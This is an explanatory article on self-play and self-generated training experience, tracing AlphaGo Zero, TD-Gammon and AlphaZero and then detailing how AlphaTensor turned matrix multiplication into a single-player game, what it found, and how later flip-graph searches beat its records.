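# Self-play and self-generated experience as a route to more capable AI: AlphaTensor and after

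## How systems learn from games they play and problems they solve

In self-play, an artificial intelligence (AI) system plays against itself or attempts problems it generates, and learns from the results. It is one of several methods that use self-generated experience, meaning training data that a system produces by acting, searching or attempting problems, as opposed to data written by people. Researchers developed the idea in board games. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at Go within three days of playing itself, without learning from human games. Five years later DeepMind adapted the method to mathematics with AlphaTensor, which found ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) of certain sizes with fewer multiplications than any method people had found. Researchers have since tried related methods on language models. How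 far the approach can go is an open question. A system that doesn't copy people is not obviously limited to human ability, but it needs a setting in which it can try things and find out whether they worked, and such a setting is much easier to build for Go than for most of what people do.

In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, every training example comes with the right answer. Reinforcement learning works without these answers. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) describes a learner that observes its situation, produces an action, and receives a reward, a single number that indicates how good or bad the action was. Training makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. Delayed rewards make this hard, because a long game may yield only one number, at the end, and the learner has to divide credit for it among dozens of moves.

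The environment is the setting in which the system acts, including the rules, tasks and reward. The checker (called a "verifier" in many papers) is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded. In Go, the checker is the rules of the game. In formal mathematics it is a proof-checking program, and in programming it can be a set of tests.

### The search-and-imitate loop

AlphaGo Zero is the cleanest example of the method. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, built it around one neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. The network takes a board position $s$ and returns two things:

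$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The policy, $p$, gives a probability to each possible move. The value, $v$, estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are noise.

The program does not simply play the move that the policy rates highest. It first runs a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. For each move AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations, taking about 0.4 seconds in all. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree of continuations, at each point taking the move $a$ with the largest

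$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value the search has found so far after the move, $P$ is the policy's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term starts large for moves with a high $P$ and shrinks as the search keeps trying them, so in the long run the search chooses moves by their average value. When the search reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position once, and the program uses the result to update the average for every move along the path.

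Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 10%. The search tries A first and often. But if the positions after A keep turning out badly and the few after B look good, the simulations shift towards B, which may end up with most of the visits. The program then rescales the visit counts to add up to one, giving a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$, from which it picks its actual move.

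When the game ends, the rules supply the result $z$, which is +1 or −1. Every position from the game goes into storage together with its $\pi$ and its $z$, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

(This $c$ is a different constant.) The first term penalises a value that missed the actual result, the second penalises a policy that differs from the one the search produced, and the last penalises very large weights. In the example, training would push the policy away from A and towards B. The updated network then guides the searches in the next batch of games, and the loop repeats.

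### Why the loop can work without a teacher

Each round trains the network to immediately propose a move that it had needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from that better guess and gets further. Silver and colleagues rated the finished AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. So at the end of training, search was still finding much better moves than the network's first choice, and the network could still learn from them.

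The rules of the game supply new information by settling who won each finished game and scoring any simulation that reaches the end of one, so the search does more than recycle the network's errors. Values are therefore easiest to get right for positions near the end of a game. Once those are roughly right, a search from slightly earlier positions can rely on them, and estimates for earlier and earlier positions improve in turn. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, also point out that the network's errors tend to cancel when the search averages over a large part of the tree.

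To test what imitating people would have achieved, DeepMind's researchers also trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It reached 60.4% accuracy on positions it had not seen. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network ever did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of self-play training. The comparison controls for architecture but slightly understates the value of human data, because the imitator got no reinforcement learning afterwards.

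Self-play also works because it supplies an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game whatever moves he makes, and a reward that never varies cannot separate good moves from bad ones. Playing only weaker opponents causes the same problem, because the learner wins every game. If the learner wins with probability $q$, the variance of a win-or-lose result is proportional to $q(1-q)$, which is zero when $q$ is 0 or 1 and greatest when $q$ is one half. A copy of the learner is always equally strong, so it keeps $q$ near one half without anyone having to design a course of lessons. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe how each iteration makes the player slightly stronger, which makes the games better, which makes the next network more accurate.

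Playing a well-matched opponent still does not guarantee good play. Two copies of the same player can share a weakness that neither exploits, and earlier work had suggested that self-play training might oscillate or forget old skills. As precautions, AlphaGo Zero's designers added random noise to the policy at the start of each search so that any move might be tried, and they let a new network generate games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best. They saw no oscillation or forgetting. But AlphaGo Zero learned skills in an odd order by human standards, mastering "ladders", a capturing sequence that human beginners learn almost at once, only late in training.

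### From checkers to chess

The idea of a program learning from its own games is nearly as old as AI research. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) showed that a computer could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine play, to play better checkers than the person who had programmed it. The program scored positions by a weighted sum of features. In one of Samuel's procedures, two copies of the program played each other. One adjusted its weights after each move, while the other kept its weights fixed for the whole game and took over the first copy's weights if it lost. Samuel supplied the rules, a "sense of direction" and a list of quantities that might matter, and the program learned how much each quantity counted. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (Samuel, 1967) reported that the program, though much improved, still could not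 outplay checkers masters.

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built for backgammon around 1990, replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network. It had a value and no separate policy: it scored every legal move and played the one with the best expected outcome. It also did not wait for the end of the game to learn. After each move, the program changed its weights $w$ by

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

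where $Y_t$ is its estimate of the outcome at move $t$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the position looks better after the move than before it, the earlier estimate was too low, and the formula raises it. The number $\lambda$ controls how far back in the game the correction reaches. At the end, the true result takes the place of the next estimate.

The first games, played at random, took hundreds or even thousands of moves, while people finish a game in 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, with only the raw board as input, the network played as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from records of expert games and had expert concepts built into its input. When Tesauro gave the self-taught network the same hand-made concepts, it played much better than Neurogammon. Version 2.1 finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion, over 40 games.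 In backgammon in the early 1990s, self-play could replace human games, but human concepts still added a good deal of strength.

Computers took another two decades to master Go. The original AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, using 30 million moves according to the World Economic Forum (2017), and then improved through reinforcement learning. A separate value network learned to predict the winners of games that the policy network played against itself. One version of AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

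AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and the hand-made inputs. Its successor, AlphaZero, also dropped some Go-specific tricks, such as exploiting the symmetry of the board, and learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with nearly the same settings. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The table gives the figures from the two original papers. AlphaZero's figures date from 2017 and come from 100-game matches.

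| Training run | Games of self-play | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
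| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs built on rules and features that people had refined over many years. AlphaGo Master is the most interesting opponent in the table because it used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Its defeat suggests that this head start gave no lasting advantage and may have done harm. However, Master also kept the older hand-made inputs and an older way of evaluating positions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

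Silver, Hubert and colleagues published a fuller evaluation in December 2018, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still beat Stockfish when given a tenth of the thinking time. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo. In Go, after a new training run of 13 days, it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, though the opponent was again the short-trained version rather than the 40-day one.

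Self-play replaced human examples with a very large amount of computation, which is easy to miss in the training times. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, and trained its network on newer TPUs, 64 in the 2017 runs and 16 in those of 2018. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years on one chip, and the 13-day Go run comes to nearly 180 years. AlphaGo Zero used a "single machine with 4 TPUs" to play matches, but its training took much more hardware. 64 graphics processors updated the network, and generating the games needed far more than that. If a game of Go lasts around 200 moves, 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds a move amount to some 12 years of searching, so about 1,500 searches must have run at the same time to fit into three days.

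Mastery of one game also did not carry over to anything else. DeepMind conceded in its *AlphaZero* announcement that AI systems which master a specific skill often fail when the task changes even slightly.

### Three forms, and what people still supply

In two-player self-play, the form described so far, people supply the rules, which define the legal moves, let the search try out moves without playing them, and set the goal by determining who wins. The opponent creates the problems, so people don't have to supply any. Silver and colleagues listed everything else they had put into AlphaGo Zero: a scoring convention that works for unfinished territory, a maximum game length of 722 moves, a network whose layout matches the 19 × 19 grid, and the fact that a rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original. People also chose the network's design, which came from image recognition,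 and automatic tuning set the parameters of the search. The papers' term for this way of starting, "tabula rasa", is accurate in the sense that the system is given no knowledge of how to play well. The researchers say that the approach applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, where one side's gain is the other's loss and both see the whole board. Few problems outside games meet these conditions.

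In a single-player search game, the system has no opponent. It uses the same loop of policy, value and search to solve something like a puzzle in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor, described in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), plays a game of this kind. It loses one point for each move, and exact arithmetic confirms when the puzzle is solved. Papers often call this self-play too, though the system competes only with its own earlier scores. People have to do more here, because they must translate the real problem into a game, decide which moves to allow, choose the targets and write the reward. They also lose the automatic matching of difficulty, since a puzzle does not get easier for a beginner. The designers must find another way to give a weak player a signal it can learn from, such as a score that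 improves a little with each move saved.

In proposer–solver self-play, one role, the proposer, sets problems, and the other, the solver, attempts them. The proposer earns reward for problems that the solver can solve some of the time. This is meant to match the difficulty of the problems to the solver's ability, roughly as an equal opponent does in Go. Early versions set goals for agents in navigation and control tasks; recent ones use language models for both roles.

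One such system gives an idea of how much people still contribute. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) train a language model to prove theorems in Lean, a formal language that supplies the rules and a program to check every step of a proof. The goal is to solve a fixed set of 3,323 problems, which the researchers drew from an existing collection running from grade-school to undergraduate mathematics. The proposer writes easier problems related to the ones still unsolved. Some other systems, the paper notes, have no starting set of problems. The researchers also wrote the instructions for a third role, a "guide" that scores the proposed problems for relevance and clarity, and revised them after reading what the proposer produced in a long trial run. All three roles start from the same base model, which had already been trained on Lean proofs at large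 scale, whereas AlphaGo Zero began with random moves.

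## How AlphaTensor learned to find matrix multiplication algorithms

Before AlphaTensor could start learning, people had to turn matrix multiplication into a game. Mathematicians had done much of this work decades earlier by showing that a large family of multiplication methods corresponds to the ways of breaking up one particular three-dimensional grid of numbers. DeepMind's researchers turned breaking up the grid into a game with moves and a score, and trained a descendant of AlphaZero to play it.

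### Multiplying with fewer multiplications

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices means computing four outputs from eight inputs:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a_1 & a_2\\ a_3 & a_4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} b_1 & b_2\\ b_3 & b_4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix} c_1 & c_2\\ c_3 & c_4\end{pmatrix}$$

The schoolbook method computes $c_1 = a_1b_1 + a_2b_3$, $c_2 = a_1b_2 + a_2b_4$, $c_3 = a_3b_1 + a_4b_3$ and $c_4 = a_3b_2 + a_4b_4$, which takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven multiplications. It multiplies sums and differences of the inputs, then adds and subtracts the products to get the outputs. Two of the products are $m_3 = a_1(b_2 - b_4)$ and $m_5 = (a_1 + a_2)b_4$. Their sum is $a_1b_2 - a_1b_4 + a_1b_4 + a_2b_4$, in which the $a_1b_4$ terms cancel, leaving $c_2$. The method saves a multiplication by reusing products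 such as $m_3$, which also goes into $c_4$, and $m_5$, which also goes into $c_1$. The computer scientist Shmuel Winograd soon proved that six multiplications are never enough, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* recounts.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions, so it is a poor way to multiply two small grids of numbers. It pays off on large matrices, because the inputs can themselves be matrices. A 20,000 × 20,000 matrix is also a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are blocks of 10,000 × 10,000, and the same seven products work for the blocks. Adding two blocks is cheap compared with multiplying them. Each block multiplication can use Strassen's method again, on blocks of 5,000 × 5,000, and so on down. If $M(N)$ is the number of multiplications for two $N \times N$ matrices, then

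$$M(N) = 7\,M(N/2), \quad\text{so}\quad M(N) = 7^{\log_2 N} = N^{\log_2 7} \approx N^{2.807}$$

The schoolbook method takes $N^3$ multiplications for $N \times N$ matrices. A method that multiplies $n \times n$ matrices with $R$ multiplications gives an exponent of $\log_n R$. Two levels of Strassen's method multiply 4 × 4 matrices with $7^2 = 49$ multiplications, which gives the same exponent as one level, about 2.807. AlphaTensor's best-known method multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, which lowers the exponent to about 2.777, but it is valid only in a restricted kind of arithmetic. For matrices of size 4,096, the schoolbook method takes about 69 billion multiplications, Strassen's takes 13.8 billion, and AlphaTensor's takes 10.8 billion.

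Recursion of this kind works only if the method never swaps the order of two factors, because $AB$ and $BA$ are usually different when $A$ and $B$ are blocks. Winograd's 48-step method for 4 × 4 matrices relies on swapping, so it doesn't work on blocks. The record to beat for recursive methods in 2022 was therefore still 49 steps.

### An algorithm as a sum of simple pieces

A tensor here is a three-dimensional grid of numbers. The tensor for 2 × 2 multiplication is a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, with one axis for the $a$'s, one for the $b$'s and one for the $c$'s. The cell at $(a_i, b_j, c_k)$ is 1 if the product $a_ib_j$ is one of the terms added to get $c_k$, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells are 1, one for each schoolbook product. For $n \times n$ matrices, the cube has $n^2$ cells along each edge and contains $n^3$ ones.

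The simplest non-zero tensors have rank one. Three lists of numbers $u$, $v$ and $w$ define a rank-one tensor $u \otimes v \otimes w$, whose cell $(i,j,k)$ holds $u_iv_jw_k$. Such a tensor stands for a single multiplication: $u$ gives the combination of $a$'s on the left of the product, $v$ the combination of $b$'s on the right, and $w$ the outputs that receive the result, with their signs. For Strassen's $m_3$ the lists are $u = (1,0,0,0)$, $v = (0,1,0,-1)$ and $w = (0,1,0,1)$. So if $R$ rank-one pieces add up to the multiplication tensor,

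$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u^{(r)} \otimes v^{(r)} \otimes w^{(r)}$$

they amount to an algorithm with $R$ multiplications. The smallest $R$ for which this is possible is the tensor rank.

Mathematicians can compute the rank of an ordinary matrix efficiently, but for three-dimensional tensors the problem is NP-hard. No known method stays fast as the tensors grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even for 3 × 3 matrices, nobody knows the minimum number of multiplications. The best known method, which Julian Laderman published in 1976, takes 23. Before AlphaTensor, people had found short decompositions by hand, by numerical optimisation (which gives approximate answers that experts have to clean up) and with logic solvers. The solvers found thousands more 23-multiplication methods for the 3 × 3 case, but Fawzi and colleagues thought the solvers unlikely to work on larger tensors.

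### TensorGame

The game that DeepMind's researchers built, TensorGame, starts with the multiplication tensor on the board, $S_0 = T$. At each step the player writes down three vectors, and the program subtracts the corresponding rank-one tensor:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - u^{(t)} \otimes v^{(t)} \otimes w^{(t)}$$

The game ends when every cell is zero. The subtracted pieces then add up exactly to $T$, so they form a correct algorithm, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications. Anyone can check the algorithm by adding up its pieces and comparing the sum with $T$, cell by cell. Tammy Kolda, a consultant who has worked on tensor decomposition, complained in Communications of the ACM that nobody can verify an algorithm found in this way, but this check works even though the search is opaque.

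The player loses one point per move, so the shortest game gets the best score. A game stops after 125 moves even if the board is not clear, in which case the player loses further points equal to an upper bound on the rank of what remains. To compute the bound, the program cuts the cube into slices, each an ordinary matrix, and adds up their ranks. This penalty discourages the player from letting the game run to the limit. It also helps a weak player learn, since a player who never clears the board can still score better by leaving less on it.

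The researchers allowed only whole numbers from −2 to 2 as entries in the three vectors. For a second version of the problem, they allowed only 0 and 1 and used arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The 47-step method is for this second version.

The 2 × 2 case shows why the game is hard. The schoolbook method removes one non-zero cell per move and clears the board in eight. Strassen's method, played in its usual order, goes like this:

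| Move | Product | Outputs that use it | Non-zero cells left (8 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(a_1+a_4)(b_1+b_4)$ | $+c_1, +c_4$ | 12 |
| 2 | $(a_3+a_4)\,b_1$ | $+c_3, -c_4$ | 12 |
| 3 | $a_1(b_2-b_4)$ | $+c_2, +c_4$ | 12 |
| 4 | $a_4(b_3-b_1)$ | $+c_1, +c_3$ | 10 |
| 5 | $(a_1+a_2)\,b_4$ | $-c_1, +c_2$ | 8 |
| 6 | $(a_3-a_1)(b_1+b_2)$ | $+c_4$ | 4 |
| 7 | $(a_2-a_4)(b_3+b_4)$ | $+c_1$ | 0 |

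Strassen's first product covers eight cells, of which only two, $a_1b_1$ in $c_1$ and $a_4b_4$ in $c_4$, held a 1. Subtracting it clears those two and puts a −1 in the other six. After four moves, Strassen's board still has more non-zero cells than at the start, while the schoolbook player has cleared half. The bound behind the penalty is also misleading, because it rises from 8 to 10 after Strassen's first move even though six more moves are enough. A player who always leaves as few non-zero cells as possible will follow the schoolbook method and finish in eight moves. To find the seven-move game, the agent has to recognise that a board with more non-zero cells can be closer to the end.

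The number of possible moves makes this much harder for larger matrices. For 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2, each of the three vectors has 16 entries that are 0 or 1, and none of the vectors may be all zeros. That leaves

$$(2^{16}-1)^3 \approx 2^{48} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{14}$$

moves at every step, against a few hundred at most in Go. With five allowed coefficients the count is about $5^{48}$, or 3.6 × 10³³. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, cite a figure of this size for one of their settings.

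### How the agent plays

AlphaTensor keeps AlphaZero's loop of policy, value and search, but no network can list a probability for each of 10¹⁴ legal moves. AlphaTensor's policy instead generates a move in parts, each depending on those before it, much as a language model generates a sentence. At each new position, the policy samples 32 moves, and the search considers only these. Fawzi and colleagues ran 200 simulations per search early in training and 800 later. Because the order of subtractions doesn't affect the result, many sequences of moves lead to the same tensor, and the search merges them.

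AlphaZero's network estimates the average result from a position, whereas AlphaTensor's network predicts the distribution of likely scores, and the search uses the average of roughly the best quarter. Suppose that games from board A always need 30 more moves, while games from board B need 25 a quarter of the time and 40 otherwise. Board A needs fewer moves on average, but an agent that plays many games and keeps only the best one should choose board B. This optimism suits TensorGame because it has no opponent and no chance events, so a good sequence of moves works every time. In a game with an opponent, it would be dangerous because the opponent could steer play towards the bad outcomes.

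### Running the problem backwards

TensorGame is harder to start learning than Go because random subtractions almost never reduce a large tensor to zero, while a Go game between two random players still produces a winner. There were also few good human decompositions to imitate.

Taking a tensor apart is hard but building one is trivial, so the researchers generated training data by working backwards. They drew vectors at random, formed rank-one tensors from them, and added these up to get a tensor with a known decomposition. They made five million of these pairs, which they call synthetic demonstrations, each with between 1 and 125 rank-one tensors. About 80% of the vector entries were zero in ordinary arithmetic, and about half in arithmetic modulo 2. They trained the network to take a tensor and propose one of its rank-one tensors as the next move.

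These demonstrations are imperfect examples of play. Random tensors have different properties from the tensors for matrix multiplication, and the recorded decomposition need not be the shortest. DeepMind's researchers removed only the obviously redundant terms, those with an all-zero vector. *OpenTensor* (2024), an attempt to reproduce the system, applied a stricter test and found redundancy in over 70% of the tensors generated this way. It also presents a method for multiplying 2 × 2 matrices that uses eight multiplications, the same number as the schoolbook method.

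For the first 10,000 of 600,000 training steps, demonstrations made up 90% of the training data and the agent's own games made up the other 10%. After that, 70% of the data came from the agent's own games, 25% from demonstrations and 5% from replays of the best games so far.

### Symmetries and transfer

The same matrix multiplication can appear on the board in many forms. One can describe a matrix by combinations of its entries, such as $a_1 + a_2$ in place of $a_1$, as long as the original entries can be recovered. This change of basis produces a different cube with the same rank, and a decomposition of the new cube translates back into one for the original. The researchers generated 100,000 changes of basis and had AlphaTensor play nearly every game in one of them.

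This gave the agent 100,000 versions of each puzzle, and it needed to solve only one. The variety also made it try different lines of play. The agent could reach more algorithms too, because a decomposition that uses only the numbers −2 to 2 in one basis can use other numbers when converted back to the original. Some of AlphaTensor's 4 × 4 algorithms contain −3 and −4, which it could never have played directly.

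The designers also built several smaller symmetries into the system. Before the network evaluates a position, the program randomly reorders the position's coordinates and flips some of their signs. Flipping the signs of two of a move's three vectors leaves the move unchanged, so the network learns only one version, chosen by a fixed convention. Swapping two moves in a finished game gives another valid game, which the program uses as an extra training example. The network is a transformer, the design behind language models, adapted to treat the cube as three flat grids and to ignore the order of their rows and columns.

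One agent learned all matrix sizes up to 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 together, with a target drawn at random for each game. This helped produce the best-known result, a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications. An agent trained only on that case got no further than 49. To find out why, the researchers started new agents with some of the earlier solutions among their demonstrations. An agent given solutions for both 3 × 3 by 3 × 4 and 3 × 4 by 4 × 4 matrices quickly found 47-multiplication methods for the 4 × 4 case, but an agent given solutions for only one of these sizes did not. The smaller sizes seem to have given the agent problems of gradually increasing difficulty, much as a well-matched opponent does in Go, although here people chose the sizes.

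Each AlphaTensor training run took about a week to converge, with 1,600 actors playing games on Google's TPU v4 chips while 64 TPU v3 cores updated the network. If every actor had its own chip, the games for one run took about 30 years of chip time. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023), which tackles the same problem with constraint programming, puts AlphaTensor's training at 64 TPUs for a week, but that count leaves out the machines that played the games. The published results come from several runs, and Kolda pointed out to Communications of the ACM that outsiders don't know how much computation the project used in total.

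### What AlphaTensor found

Fawzi and colleagues report that AlphaTensor matched or beat the best known method for all 20 combinations of matrix sizes they list. It improved on the best known method for five sizes modulo 2 and for three in ordinary arithmetic. The table gives the number of multiplications for the improved sizes, with the 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 cases for comparison.

| Matrices | Schoolbook | Best known before | AlphaTensor, modulo 2 | AlphaTensor, ordinary arithmetic |
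|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 by 2 × 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 × 3 by 3 × 3 | 27 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 64 | 49 | 47 | 49 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 125 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 5 | 60 | 48 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | 80 | 64 | 63 | 63 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 100 | 80 | 76 | 76 |

The 47-step method attracted the most attention, because no one had improved on Strassen's 49 steps for half a century. The new method is correct only modulo 2, a condition that the report in Communications of the ACM leaves out. Some of its 1s might have to be −1s in ordinary arithmetic, so the researchers used a logic solver to look for signs that would make it work. The solver proved that no such choice of signs exists for AlphaTensor's 47-step methods or for its 96-step methods for 5 × 5 matrices. Other methods of the same length might still work in ordinary arithmetic.

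In ordinary arithmetic the largest reduction was for 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 matrices, from 80 multiplications to 76, but this method does not beat Strassen's on large matrices. Alternating it with its two rotated versions (5 × 5 by 5 × 4 and 5 × 4 by 4 × 5) multiplies 100 × 100 matrices with $76^3$ multiplications, which gives an exponent of about 2.82, slightly worse than Strassen's 2.807. The 47-step method is the only directly learned result with a better exponent than Strassen's, and even its 2.777 is not a record. An existing 40-step method for 6 × 3 by 3 × 3 matrices, which the researchers used as a building block, has an exponent of about 2.774 in ordinary arithmetic. Theorists had brought the exponent down to 2.3729, with algorithms that are faster only for astronomically large matrices. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared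 that record, told Quanta Magazine that she found the AlphaTensor result "a little overhyped" and regarded the system as another tool. Researchers have since improved on several of AlphaTensor's multiplication counts.

The researchers then combined methods for small matrices into methods for larger ones, and improved the known results for more than 70 sizes up to 12 × 12. This step involved no learning, only a program that tried the ways of cutting a large matrix into blocks and counted the multiplications each would take. For example, a 5 × 8 matrix can be multiplied by an 8 × 10 matrix using four block products that take 47 multiplications each, a count AlphaTensor found, and three that take 33 each, which was already known. The total is 287 multiplications, compared with the previous best of 291.

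AlphaTensor also found many different methods with the same number of steps. All seven-step methods for 2 × 2 matrices are the same up to symmetry. For 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, the only 49-step method previously known to work on blocks was Strassen's applied twice. AlphaTensor produced over 50,000 others, and Fawzi and colleagues proved that at least 14,235 of them differ from it and from one another by more than symmetry. At least one has slightly tighter bounds on its rounding errors than Strassen's, though the reward did not favour this.

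The same game works for any operation that is linear in each of its two inputs. One example is multiplying a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. The best known methods took about $n^2$ multiplications for size $n$. AlphaTensor solved the cases from $n = 3$ to $n = 6$, and the researchers noticed a common structure in many of its solutions. They used it to work out a general method that takes $(n-1)(n+2)/2$ multiplications, about half as many, and proved it correct. For large $n$, no method can use substantially fewer.

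In another experiment, a server compiled the algorithm after each successful game, timed it on a real chip and added a bonus for a short running time. This measurement was noisy, unlike the check for a clear board. Repeated timings put one algorithm's advantage over two-level Strassen anywhere from 4% to 11.6%. The researchers therefore timed each candidate side by side with Strassen's method and tested the most promising ones on up to 17 machines. At the size used in training, 8,192 × 8,192, the resulting algorithms were 8.5% faster than standard multiplication on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and 10.3% faster on a TPU v2, compared with 4.3% and 6.6% for two-level Strassen. Each algorithm lost more than half of its advantage on the other chip.

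DeepMind's announcement gave the gain as 10–20%, which fits the larger matrices better. On the graphics processor, the gain reached 23.9% at size 20,480, but two-level Strassen achieved 21.3% at the same size, so AlphaTensor's own contribution was small.

### What "from scratch" means here

Fawzi and colleagues describe AlphaTensor as "trained from scratch", and they add in the announcement that it started without any knowledge of existing matrix multiplication algorithms. This is accurate in the sense that nobody gave the agent Strassen's method, Laderman's or any other human algorithm to copy. It rediscovered both Strassen's and Laderman's methods, and it had no opponent to play against.

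People supplied the game, the targets and the allowed moves. Fawzi told Communications of the ACM that finding this formulation was an important part of the contribution. The researchers acknowledge that restricting the coefficients could make the agent miss efficient algorithms. For example, AlphaTensor could not have found a method that needs a coefficient of one half, because the allowed moves and the changes of basis both produce only whole numbers.

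Applying AlphaTensor to new problems could require more design work. In a test, it rediscovered the Fourier transform in arithmetic modulo 17, but only after the researchers had split each move into three, given the network extra inputs, added two penalties to the reward and tripled the number of changes of basis.

Fawzi and colleagues measured how much the main components mattered by removing one at a time and repeating the search for 4 × 4 methods in ordinary arithmetic.

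| Version of AlphaTensor | Multiplications in the best 4 × 4 method found |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 49 |
| Without predicting score ranges by quantiles | 52 |
| Without replaying the best games | 52 |
| Without random reordering and sign changes | 53 |
| Without changes of basis | 58 |
| Without its own games (demonstrations only) | 60 |
| Without synthetic demonstrations | 64 |

The comparison gives one figure per version and no spread between runs, so the differences between 52 and 53 multiplications may mean little. The large gaps are more informative. The agent needed nine more multiplications without changes of basis, a component that comes directly from human knowledge of the problem's symmetry.

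Without synthetic demonstrations, AlphaTensor still had the search, the symmetries and its own games, but it did no better than the schoolbook method's 64 multiplications. With the search and demonstrations but no games of its own, it reached 60, and with both sources of data it reached 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the training as a mixture of self-play and supervised learning, which is more accurate than calling it self-play alone. Both kinds of data came from computation rather than human examples. The agent generated the games by playing, but the demonstrations came from a procedure that people devised because they knew that the problem is easy to run in reverse.

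## Later matrix multiplication records and what they say about AlphaTensor's method

AlphaTensor's records did not last long, and most of the searches that beat them used no neural network. This makes matrix multiplication a good test of whether AlphaTensor's discoveries depended on its method. If a much simpler search finds the same algorithms, then learning from self-generated games was only one way to find them.

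Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) published the first reply in October 2022, the same month that AlphaTensor's results appeared. Their paper, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5}*, gave a method for multiplying 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 with 95 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor's 96. (The letters in the title are the initials of the AlphaTensor paper's 13 authors.) The two mathematicians started from AlphaTensor's method and transformed it until one multiplication became unnecessary. They also found a new method for 4 × 4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications, this time starting from the schoolbook method, which uses 64.

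### Random walks between algorithms

*Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022) explained the technique two months later. A flip-graph search starts with a correct algorithm and makes only changes that keep it correct, whereas AlphaTensor reaches a correct algorithm only if it reduces the tensor to zero.

The basic change, a flip, applies to any two products that share a factor. In the schoolbook method for 2 × 2 matrices, $a_1b_1$ goes into $c_1$ and $a_1b_2$ goes into $c_2$. A flip replaces the first product with $a_1(b_1+b_2)$, which still goes into $c_1$, and corrects the error by also subtracting $a_1b_2$ from $c_1$. In tensor form,

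$$u \otimes v \otimes w + u \otimes v' \otimes w' = u \otimes (v+v') \otimes w + u \otimes v' \otimes (w'-w)$$

The number of multiplications stays the same. But after many flips, two products may come to agree in two of their three lists, and then they merge into one:

$$u \otimes v \otimes w + u \otimes v \otimes w' = u \otimes v \otimes (w+w')$$

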